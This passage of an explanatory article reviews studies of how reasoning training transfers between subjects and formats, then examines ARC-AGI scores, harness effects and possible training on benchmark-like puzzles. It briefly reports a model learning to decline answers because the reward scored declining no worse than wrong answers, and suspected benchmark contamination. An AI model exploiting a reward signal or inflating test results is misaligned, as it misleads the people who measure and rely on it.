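An earlier version of the study attributed the difference to reinforcement learning itself. In the ICML version, Huan and colleagues attribute it more specifically to on-policy training, which they conclude helps transfer whether the training signal comes from reinforcement learning or from supervised learning. Training is on-policy if a model learns from its own outputs, and off-policy if it learns from text from elsewhere. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, and imitating a larger model is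 off-policy. But a model can also imitate its own correct solutions, which is both supervised and on-policy.

*One-Token Rollout* (2025) provides similar evidence. It applies a technique from reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning and reports better results than ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, programming and general reasoning.

A plausible reason is that a model's own solutions already consist of words it was likely to write, so training on them changes its weights only slightly. A larger model's solutions contain many words that the smaller model would rarely choose, so learning to imitate them requires bigger changes to weights the smaller model also uses for conversation, common sense and other tasks.

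The rule has exceptions. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, another ICML paper, finds that imitating long chains of thought can transfer to other subjects, depending on data quality, the original model's ability and the length of training. As training went on, performance on other subjects fell, then recovered and improved, so an experiment stopped during the dip would show a failure that more training would have reversed. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee transfer either. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking Barriers* that its gains carried over inconsistently and could vanish on subjects with different patterns of reasoning.

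### How far training moves a model from its starting point

Off-policy training may do harm by changing a model too much. Huan and colleagues measured how much training changed a model's hidden states and the words it produced.

They gave the original and trained models the same questions and applied principal component analysis to the hidden states. This method finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They kept two directions, averaged the positions over all layers and calculated how far training had moved this average.

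| Training | Shift on mathematics | Shift on other reasoning | Shift on tasks that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, thinking on | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| Imitation, thinking off | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |

Reinforcement learning moved the hidden states least in every column. But in the last column, its shift was nearly the same as that of imitation with thinking on, even though the two models averaged 53.2% and 21.1% on those tasks. The size of the shift therefore cannot explain the loss in performance on its own. Two directions also capture only part of what a network with thousands of dimensions represents.

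The changes in wording fit the explanation better. The researchers measured KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their probabilities move further apart. On an instruction-following benchmark, the divergence from the original model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after imitation with thinking off. On a set of mathematics problems, the figures were 0.084 and 0.372. Imitation on mathematics therefore changed how the model responded to requests unrelated to mathematics.

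In one example, the models had to write an email telling a boss that the sender was quitting, with the title in double angle brackets. After reinforcement learning, only 14 tokens in the response differed from the original model's first choice. After imitation, the model approached the email the way it had learned to work through mathematics problems, and 158 tokens differed, including "Wait" several times and words such as "Hmm", "Alternatively" and "check".

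Part of that difference may come from longer responses, which give more chances for a token to differ. The evidence is also correlational. A stronger test would limit how far the model could drift during imitation and check whether it then kept its other abilities.

### Training on logic helps mathematics more than the reverse

Huan and colleagues trained on one subject, while Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained separately on four. In each run, they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems in either mathematics, science, logic or puzzles.

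The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose A says, "B is a knave," and B says, "We are both knights." If A were a knave, B would be a knight, but then B's statement would be false. So A is a knight and B is a knave. The puzzles came from a collection of 36 other types.

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
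|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at the start | 36–42% | 8–11% | 20–22% | 2–3% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 19.6% | 30.3% | 5.9% |
| Science | 62.6% | 36.9% | 25.9% | 3.9% |
| Logic | 60.6% | 21.5% | 97.7% | 6.2% |
| Puzzles | 58.4% | 29.2% | 32.9% | 29.0% |

Training on any subject raised the mathematics score by at least 18 percentage points. The logic score reached 97.7% after training on logic but stayed between 26% and 33% after training on any other subject. Logic training raised the mathematics score by 24 points, but mathematics training raised the logic score by only 9.

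Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics, a moderate amount of science, and little logic or puzzles of this kind. On this view, training on any subject can bring out mathematical ability the model already has, but the model has to learn to solve knights-and-knaves problems from suitable examples. This agrees with the finding that reinforcement learning needs a minimum of earlier exposure. But the researchers did not measure what was in the data, so the scores are their only evidence for the difference in exposure.

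Another possibility is that training in any subject taught the model to finish its work and present an answer properly. The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The model started at 8% to 11%, which means it often failed to give a usable answer. After training on mathematics or logic, it still scored below 25%, so those gains are not good evidence of better scientific reasoning. Some of the rise in mathematics scores could have the same cause.

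Small differences in the table also mean little. Elsewhere in the paper, the same kind of single-subject training gives 82.8% on mathematics instead of the table's 66.3%, and 88.1% on logic instead of 97.7%. The gap between logic training and everything else is far too large for these variations to matter.

### One subject can undo another

Yang and colleagues then trained the model on two subjects in succession. When it learned mathematics first and science second, it scored 83.3% on mathematics and 40.8% on science. When the order was reversed, it scored 77.8% and 25.4%. Its science score had been 38.3% before the mathematics training, which lowered it by nearly 13 points, close to the score expected from guessing.

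This limits the conclusion that on-policy training protects other abilities. Every stage here used reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, and one stage still damaged abilities the model had learned in an earlier one. Abilities from pre-training may be more robust than those a model has just learned from 5,000 problems.

Mixing the subjects avoided most of the damage. When the model trained on all three together, it scored 80.4% on mathematics, 40.0% on science and 95.4% on logic. When it trained on science, then mathematics, then logic, which was the worst sequence, it scored 78.2% on mathematics, 27.0% on science and 63.8% on logic. The logic score is surprisingly low given that logic came last, which suggests that the earlier training made logic harder to learn.

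### From puzzles to hard mathematics

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case of transfer between subjects in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. They started with a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 that had learned mathematics in pre-training and instruction tuning, then trained it further on four kinds of puzzle and no mathematics problems. In one of the puzzles, Bridges, the player connects numbered islands so that each has as many bridges as its number.

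The model could hardly solve the puzzles at first, so reinforcement learning would have had almost no successes to reward. The researchers first trained it to imitate correct solutions from a DeepSeek reasoning model, then used reinforcement learning. They tested each version on 100 difficult competition problems, giving it 32 attempts at each.

| Stage of training | Pass@32 on hard mathematics |
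|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 16% |
| After imitating puzzle solutions | 23% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 29% |
| After reinforcement learning with a bonus for unusual solutions | 36% |

The last two rows are alternatives that both start from the imitation stage. The bonus rewarded correct solutions that the model was unlikely to write before reinforcement learning.

To find out what transferred, Maniparambil and colleagues built a classifier that labels each passage in a chain of thought by its function, such as calculating, checking, trying a hypothesis or backtracking. On the mathematics problems, the original model wrote an average of 2.8 passages per attempt and almost never checked its work. After it was trained to imitate puzzle solutions, it averaged 19.6 passages, of which 4.0 were checks. It also began to try hypotheses and backtrack.

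Ordinary reinforcement learning then roughly doubled the length of the longest unbroken run of calculating, checking and setting up. But it reduced the number of hypotheses by 70% and backtracking by 80%. The model had become good at choosing a productive approach to the puzzles, so it had less need to explore alternatives. The bonus for unusual solutions restored much of this exploration, and the mathematics score rose by another 7 points.

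This is good evidence that puzzle training can improve a model's mathematics, but it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on the puzzles. The original model wrote very short solutions, and learning to write at length about almost anything might have helped. Training a control model to imitate equally long solutions to unrelated problems would test this. Length doesn't explain everything, because the version with the bonus did best with shorter runs of calculation than the ordinary version. Gains elsewhere were smaller. On 123 problems from another competition, the best version scored 49.6%, compared with 46.3% after imitation, a difference of four problems.

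The first 7 points also came from imitating another model, which is off-policy. Maniparambil and colleagues measured the benefits for mathematics and puzzles but did not measure the effect on conversation or following instructions, where Huan and colleagues found the damage. Imitation may have helped one group of tasks and harmed the other in both studies.

### Why transfer depends on direction

The results from puzzles and logic mostly concern opposite directions of transfer, so they conflict less than they appear to. Yang and colleagues also found that training on puzzles improved performance in mathematics. Transfer failed from mathematics to logic and puzzles, a direction that Maniparambil and colleagues did not test. Three differences could explain the pattern.

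Pre-training coverage best explains the results of both studies. OLMo 3 had already learned mathematics, and Maniparambil and colleagues attribute its gains to better searching and checking, not to new mathematical knowledge. The same model had almost no skill at the puzzles until it was given worked solutions. If coverage is the reason, training on mathematics should improve logic much more in a model whose pre-training data included plenty of logic problems. Researchers could test this by pre-training small models on different amounts of logic, as others have done with arithmetic stories.

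The choice of measure also matters, but it cannot explain the direction of transfer. The bonus for unusual solutions gave a modest advantage on a single attempt, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts. Allowing many attempts would reveal very little on knights and knaves, however, because a problem with two people has only four possible answers, and 32 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. Answers to hard competition problems are much harder to guess.

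Shared steps help explain why transfer happens. Mathematics and puzzles both require planning, checking and sometimes backtracking. But shared steps alone would predict equal transfer in both directions. Unequal transfer may depend on which steps a model practises. A knights-and-knaves problem requires it to assume something and look for a contradiction, while many mathematics problems only need a direct calculation. Training on those mathematics problems would then do little for the steps that logic needs. Counting the assumptions and contradictions in solutions from both kinds of training would test this explanation.

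### Deduction, induction and abduction

Logic, mathematics and puzzles each involve many kinds of reasoning. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied transfer between three narrower types of reasoning, using symbolic problems that require no knowledge of the world.

- Deduction means drawing a conclusion that must follow. The model had to find truth values that satisfy a formula. For "(A or B) and not A", A must be false and B true.
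- Induction means inferring a rule from examples. The model had to continue a sequence such as 3, 5, 10, 12, 24, where the pattern alternates between adding 2 and doubling. The next number is 26.
- Abduction means finding an explanation. Given a rule such as "if P and Q, then R" and the goal R, the model had to work backwards to the facts that would make R true.

The researchers had two larger models write solutions to these problems. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on one type of problem at a time, using four fine-tuning methods. Each experiment had 16 versions, one for each combination of larger model, smaller model and method.

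Training on deduction transferred most widely, improving induction in nine of the 16 versions and abduction in nine. Training on abduction improved deduction in only four and induction in five. In one set-up, Qwen3-8B scored 73.0% on induction and 34.7% on abduction after training on deduction. After training on induction, it scored 89.0% on deduction, up from about 80% before training, but only 11.0% on abduction. Training on abduction lowered its deduction score to 74.7%.

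The similarity between two types of reasoning doesn't predict well how much training on one helps with the other. Abduction and deduction didn't help each other equally, even though abduction in these problems runs the rules of deduction backwards.

On five realistic benchmarks in ordinary language, the best average scores were as follows.

| Trained on | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
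| Deduction | 58.7% | 70.1% |
| Induction | 57.6% | 69.5% |
| Abduction | 56.8% | 69.3% |
| All three types | 56.1% | 69.0% |

Induction training did slightly better on average than abduction training. Abduction training should have had an advantage, because several of these benchmarks, including one made of detective stories, require finding the most plausible explanation of some events. The ranking is more convincing for Llama than for Qwen3-8B, whose results in the table span only 1.1 points.

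The low quality of the abductive solutions may explain why training on them transferred poorly. The larger Llama model, which wrote many of them, solved only 16% of abduction problems in the test, compared with 33% for deduction and 55% for induction. Cao and colleagues did not remove wrong solutions, so if the same rate held for the training problems, about five out of six of the model's abductive solutions were wrong. The experiment therefore does not establish whether abduction itself transfers poorly or the models had poor examples of it.

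Yet smaller models trained on this same model's deductive solutions, most of which were probably wrong too, had the best averages on the realistic benchmarks. They may have learned to set out premises and check them one by one, which could help even when the conclusions were wrong. They may also have learned something about how to answer. Either would count as transfer by the usual measure without showing that the models had learned deduction in the strict sense.

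### One procedure in symbols and in words

A model may also fail to transfer a procedure when only its presentation changes. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the task of finding the shortest time in which someone could finish a job with unlimited help. Suppose chopping vegetables takes 10 minutes, boiling water takes 5, and cooking takes 20 and can only begin after both. The water can boil during the chopping, so the answer is 30 minutes.

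The researchers wrote each problem as a description in ordinary language, as a graph showing which steps must come before others, and as a Python function with its input. All three versions have the same solution, the longest path through the graph. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on one version and tested them on all three.

Models trained on the graph or code version scored high on that version but improved little or not at all on the ordinary-language version. Larger models showed the same pattern. Reinforcement learning did best on the version it trained on, but its advantage shrank on the others. Training a small model to imitate a larger one also generalised better than training it on its own correct solutions, contrary to the on-policy explanation. The larger model may have provided good solutions to problems the small one could not yet solve.

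Training on symbols was still useful as preparation. Lin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 40 steps on graphs and then 40 more on ordinary language.

| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Score in ordinary language |
|---|---|
| 80 steps of ordinary language | 69.8% |
| 40 steps of graphs, then 40 of ordinary language | 78.2% |
| 40 steps of ordinary language, then 40 of graphs | 43.1% |

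The score in the middle row equals that of GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024 that had no special training on the task. It also beats the score of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters trained for 40 steps in ordinary language. Practice on graphs barely transferred by itself, but it made later practice in ordinary language more effective, so a test given straight after the graph training would not have shown most of its benefit.

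The training method mattered as well as the order. Supervised fine-tuning on answers for both stages gave a score of 24.9%, hardly better than the 24.4% from ordinary language alone.

A model trained on mathematics in code and then in ordinary language scored 23.0% on physics, compared with 13.5% for one trained on mathematics only in ordinary language. When the models were trained on physics instead, starting with code made almost no difference to scores on either mathematics or physics.

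### Signals of success shared by 25 tasks

All of these experiments infer shared skills from test scores. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, looked for them inside two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their method has three steps:

1. The model solves a problem with a chain of thought, and the researchers save its hidden state at each token.
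2. The model receives the same problem with an instruction to answer at once. The researchers replace its last hidden state with a saved one. If it then answers correctly, they label the saved state "recovering", and otherwise "failed".
3. They train a linear probe, a simple formula that takes a hidden state and estimates whether it is recovering.

They did this for 25 tasks in arithmetic, logic, time, space, language, causation, and common sense. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen recovering state above a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On new questions from their own tasks, the probes averaged 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

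They then used each probe on the other 24 tasks, which gives 600 pairs. In both models, the probe did better than chance on 587 of them. The average score was higher when both tasks were of the same reasoning type (0.71 for Llama and 0.67 for Qwen) than when they were of different types (0.65 and 0.62). Llama's scores between arithmetic and other types were lower, ranging from 0.55 to 0.63.

A small part of what distinguishes a useful hidden state is therefore common to many tasks. The advantage of sharing a reasoning type is only about 0.05. The common part could be something simple, such as having an answer ready to write, rather than a general method of reasoning.

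Another of their results suggests that the common part is not enough to solve problems. For each question, they calculated a direction that points towards its recovering states and away from its failed ones. Turning Llama's hidden state to this direction raised its average accuracy without a chain of thought from 46% to 85%. But calculating the direction requires knowing which states led to the right answer, so the method is not yet practical. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%, because what helped was specific to each question, even within a single task.

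### When a new answer format looks like transfer

A benchmark usually gives no credit for a correct answer that its scoring program cannot find. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of problems but puts the answer in the required place only 20% of the time. If the two are independent, it scores 12%. Training that teaches no reasoning but gets the model to put the answer in the required place 95% of the time would raise the score to 57%.

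In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to disprove false mathematical claims, each made by removing a condition from a true theorem. For example, a continuous function on a closed interval is bounded, but without the word "closed" the claim is false, because 1/x has no upper limit between 0 and 1. They first trained the model to imitate counterexamples, then used reinforcement learning. Finally, they tested it on ordinary mathematics problems, none of which appeared in training.

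| Benchmark | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| GSM8K | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

Zouak and colleagues explain that the original model scored 0.13 on MATH-500 largely because it did not follow the answer template, which imitation taught it to do. The rise to 0.65 therefore overstates how much learning to disprove claims helped the model solve problems. On GSM8K, where the original model already presented its answers correctly, imitation brought no gain and reinforcement learning added 5 points. That gain is a better estimate of how much the model's reasoning improved, although a starting score of 0.83 left less room for improvement.

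The paper is inconsistent about this. Its discussion later cites the full 52-point gain on MATH-500 as some of the strongest evidence for transferable reasoning, but 42 of those points came during the imitation stage, which made no difference on GSM8K.

Training a model to respond in one format can also hide an ability it still has. After learning to imitate counterexamples from a training set of only false claims, the model tried to disprove everything. With the prompt used in training, the share of true theorems it recognised fell from 27% to zero in all four runs. When asked directly whether a theorem was true or false, it still recognised 21% in the run reported in detail, down from 36%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete success raised the share with the training prompt to 66%, without showing the model any true theorems. Under this reward, declining to give a counterexample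 scored no worse than giving a wrong one, so the model learned that it could decline. Giving partial credit for unsuccessful attempts removed the incentive to decline, and the share reached only 33%.

Other features of an answer also transfer between tasks. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.2 3B on nine datasets and tested each copy on a range of tasks. The original model scored 9.8% on GSM8K. Training on Goat, a set of arithmetic problems, raised this to 13.4%, and training on code raised it to 19.2%. Goat is closer to GSM8K in subject, but its answers are short, while the code solutions are about as long as GSM8K solutions. Even training on the sentiment of product reviews raised the score more than Goat did, to 14.6%.

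The balance of answers in the training data had a similar effect. When Krishna and colleagues trained a model on product reviews in their natural proportions, it classified 77.2% of film reviews correctly. When they increased the share of negative product reviews from about 20% to 50%, accuracy fell to 57.8%, and the model classified too many film reviews as negative.

Researchers can check for such effects by reporting how many answers the scoring program could read before and after training, and by giving the original model a few examples of the required format. They can also train a control model on the same format with unrelated content. If the control improves as much, the gain did not come from the subject of the training data.

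## New puzzles and games in the ARC-AGI tests

One way to test solvers on unfamiliar problems is to write every problem from scratch. The best-known example is the ARC-AGI series (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), which the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that changes the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The format resembles letter-string analogies, but every puzzle has its own rule. The third version consists of small computer games without instructions.

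Chollet argued that skill at a particular task is a poor measure of intelligence, because enough training can produce that skill. A program can beat every human at Go and be unable to do anything else. He instead proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills.

The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how they resist memorisation. Each puzzle is unique, so a model cannot recall its answer, and has too few examples for ordinary statistical learning. The puzzles rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, so knowing a lot about the world helps little. ARC Prize also keeps the puzzles used for official scores private.

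### A puzzle and a game

Some puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, use symbols whose meaning the solver must work out. In a simplified example, each grid contains grey shapes and a small key. The key shows one coloured shape with one hole and another with two. In the answer, each grey shape takes the colour of the key shape with the same number of holes.

| | Key shape with one hole | Key shape with two holes | A grey shape with two holes becomes |
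|---|---|---|---|
| First example | Red | Green | Green |
| Second example | Blue | Red | Red |
| Test | Green | Yellow | Yellow |

The rule "two holes means green" fits the first example but fails on the second. The solver has to notice that the number of holes matters, rather than size or position, and read the new key each time.

ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 people without special training, who took about five minutes per puzzle on average. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two non-experts solved each puzzle.

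In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action at a time, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell. The player gets no instructions on what the actions do or how to win. In a game called s5i5, for example, clicking certain cells lengthens, shortens or rotates coloured parts of the grid. The player has to discover which cell controls which part, work out the level's goal, and find a sequence of changes that reaches it. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

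Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them completed on their first attempt. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, and a typical person may not solve them all.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the player takes. If the human baseline is 10 actions and a model takes 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. The baseline comes from a middle-ranking player among those who finished the level, so people who fail or take many more actions score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level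 is worth 1/15 of the total, so a player who matched the baseline on the first level of every such game and then stopped would score about 7%.

### Scores from May 2025 to September 2026

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% |
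| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The o3 score comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and Opus 4.5's comes from ARC Prize's review of 2025. Astra's 95.0% is from OpenAI's own table. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the July scores, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the last two scores. Scores on the two tests are not comparable, because ARC-AGI-2 counts puzzles solved and ARC-AGI-3 also measures efficiency.

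ARC Prize has revised the launch scores for ARC-AGI-3. In March 2026, it compared models with the second-best of ten human players, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The April version of the paper uses the easier baseline described above, and Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%. Both scores are far below the 7% available for the first levels alone.

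### How the harness affects the score

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. It sends the model each new grid, passes the model's action back to the game, and determines how much of earlier play the model can see. ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for all developers and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing context. For Astra, these features keep the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and replace a long history with a summary, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

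OpenAI argued in July 2026 that the official harness made its models look worse than they were. The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which left room for at most 42 grids of 4,096 cells each. When GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and used compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about one-sixth as much.

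The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning for Astra too. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best score on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, it did better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). This may be because it wrote more of its working in its visible replies, which the harness keeps, when reasoning effort was set to "none".

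ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness provides all the information a player needs, that a future AGI should be able to manage its own notes, and that a common interface makes comparisons between companies fair. The case for the other harness is that people remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and models in the products customers use also retain their earlier reasoning. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark.

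Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. On the Standard harness alone, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a large improvement in a few months, and it has at least three possible explanations.

### Training on similar puzzles

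New test puzzles can still be in-distribution, like the new sequences in the copying task, if developers can produce millions of similar puzzles for training. A model can invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, and train on the solutions that a program has verified.

ARC Prize believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence includes a chain of thought from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzles represent colours as numbers, and the prompt did not name the test or explain the numbers. Yet the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which matches ARC-AGI's colour code. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC-AGI material, but it does not show how much that training raised its score. Researchers could estimate this by giving the model the same puzzles in an unfamiliar format and comparing the drop in its score with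 the drop for a model that had never trained on such puzzles.

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data alone. The company reports that the model solved about 76% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only about 17% in ARC-AGI-2. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 therefore does not require broad ability, and ARC-AGI-2 is at least harder to solve with such narrow training.

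ARC Prize deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the 25 public ones. This makes practice on the public games less useful, but a developer could still train on many invented games in a similar style. If such training explains the gains in scores, those gains should be smaller on private games by other designers.

Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, Witness, provides some evidence for this. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that Opus 4.8 had scored only 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored lower than Opus 4.8.

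Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games. But Witness cannot show what data Anthropic used, and Anthropic has not explained the gain. The format was also not entirely new to earlier models, since ARC Prize had released three preview games in July 2025.

### Search and tools

A system can also solve an unfamiliar puzzle by trying many possibilities. If this explains a high score, the score should fall when researchers limit the system's attempts, computation or tools.

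Search alone has had modest success. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program without a neural network that searches for short rules that fit the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 test puzzles. In a 2025 contest on the preview games of ARC-AGI-3, the winning system scored 12.58%. It learned which actions were likely to change the picture and tried as many of them as it could. The contest's limits allowed up to 96,000 actions per game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025).

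Astra needed far less trial and error. On the Provider Adapter harness at its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This rules out blind search within the game, but the model could still have searched in its reasoning, because once it has worked out the rules, it can try out sequences there without affecting its score. Computation for the 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game plus bonuses. Publishing results under a fixed limit on the total text a model can write, including its private reasoning, would show how much of the score depends on lengthy reasoning.

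ARC Prize does not supply tools in its official runs, but it cannot see what developers run behind their own interfaces. In a separate test, Astra could write and run code, and it built programs for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened.

Tools designed for particular games are weaker evidence. A harness from researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another.

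### A broader skill at learning rules

The third explanation is that models have become better at learning unfamiliar rules in general. If so, the same model should also improve on new tasks that look nothing like ARC-AGI, without practice on them or a special harness.

The models' notes fit this explanation. In s5i5, Astra recorded plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step identifies a coloured part and the second is its new length. Opus 5 wrote equations for reflections. Both models were working with explicit rules, which helps explain how Astra could finish levels in so few actions. But a model could also learn to take such notes by practising on similar games, so the notes do not show which of the two explanations is correct.

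Evidence from other games is thinner. OpenAI cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, released after the model's training cutoff. This is a single success in the sequel to a well-known game, and it does not show how often the model would fail.

The explanations can all be partly right. Context management accounts for most of the gap between Astra's two scores, since both come from the same model. It cannot account for the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% on the Standard harness, which could reflect broader skill, practice on similar games, or both. Even if Astra had practised on similar games, it still had to infer the rules of each private game, which takes more than recalling an answer. The Witness results are a reason for caution about how far that ability extends, although they concern a different model.

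### Chollet's position after Astra

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, co-written by Chollet, says that language models without extended reasoning can only memorise and blend patterns from their training data. It argues that reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3, can adapt to some new problems, but only where the underlying model already knows the subject well and answers can be checked exactly during training. Human reasoning, it argues, does not depend on subject knowledge in this way.

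The games were designed to require no specialist knowledge, so Astra's success is a problem for this argument if Astra had little practice on similar games, but not if it had a lot. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra does not cover its training data.

In its September article, which Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize acknowledges that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. This contradicts ARC Prize's prediction before the launch that AI systems would need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. ARC Prize calls Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that it is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and lack the complexity of the real world.

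Critics can object that a new test appears whenever models pass the old one. ARC Prize openly aims to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people. That is a reasonable aim for a benchmark, but it means a low score on the next version would not prove that models lack general reasoning. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, models' scores stayed below 1% for only a few months.

### Benchmarks that rise together

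The same uncertainty affects results on other benchmarks, because scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise together. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that a single "general capability" score for each model captures about half of the variation across benchmarks.

In another analysis, Epoch AI compared benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks rank models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between pairs in different categories.

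Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce such data. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies performance on many tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Suppose one team at a company improves its models' mathematics every year, and another team uses unrelated data to improve their coding. Each new model beats the last on both, so the rank correlation is 1 even though training on one subject hasn't improved the other. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of models will correlate strongly for this kind of reason.

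A second, smaller pattern in the data slightly favours the contingent world. Claude models did well on tasks such as operating a computer, but were weaker at advanced mathematics and vision than their general score would suggest. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, which did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI does not consider this strong evidence, since the pattern is only borderline significant. Studies also differ in how many patterns they find. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one analysis from 2023 that found three separate abilities and another that found one.

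Controlled experiments on transfer, such as those in which one model was trained separately on four subjects, can distinguish the two worlds, while correlations cannot. For large models, Epoch AI proposes finding an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained on and checking whether its scores follow general capability. Such a benchmark is hard to identify because developers keep training data secret.

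ARC-AGI-3 was close to such a benchmark at launch, when models that led other tests scored below 1% on it. These scores are evidence against a simple version of the deep world, though the harness and strict scoring probably also lowered them.

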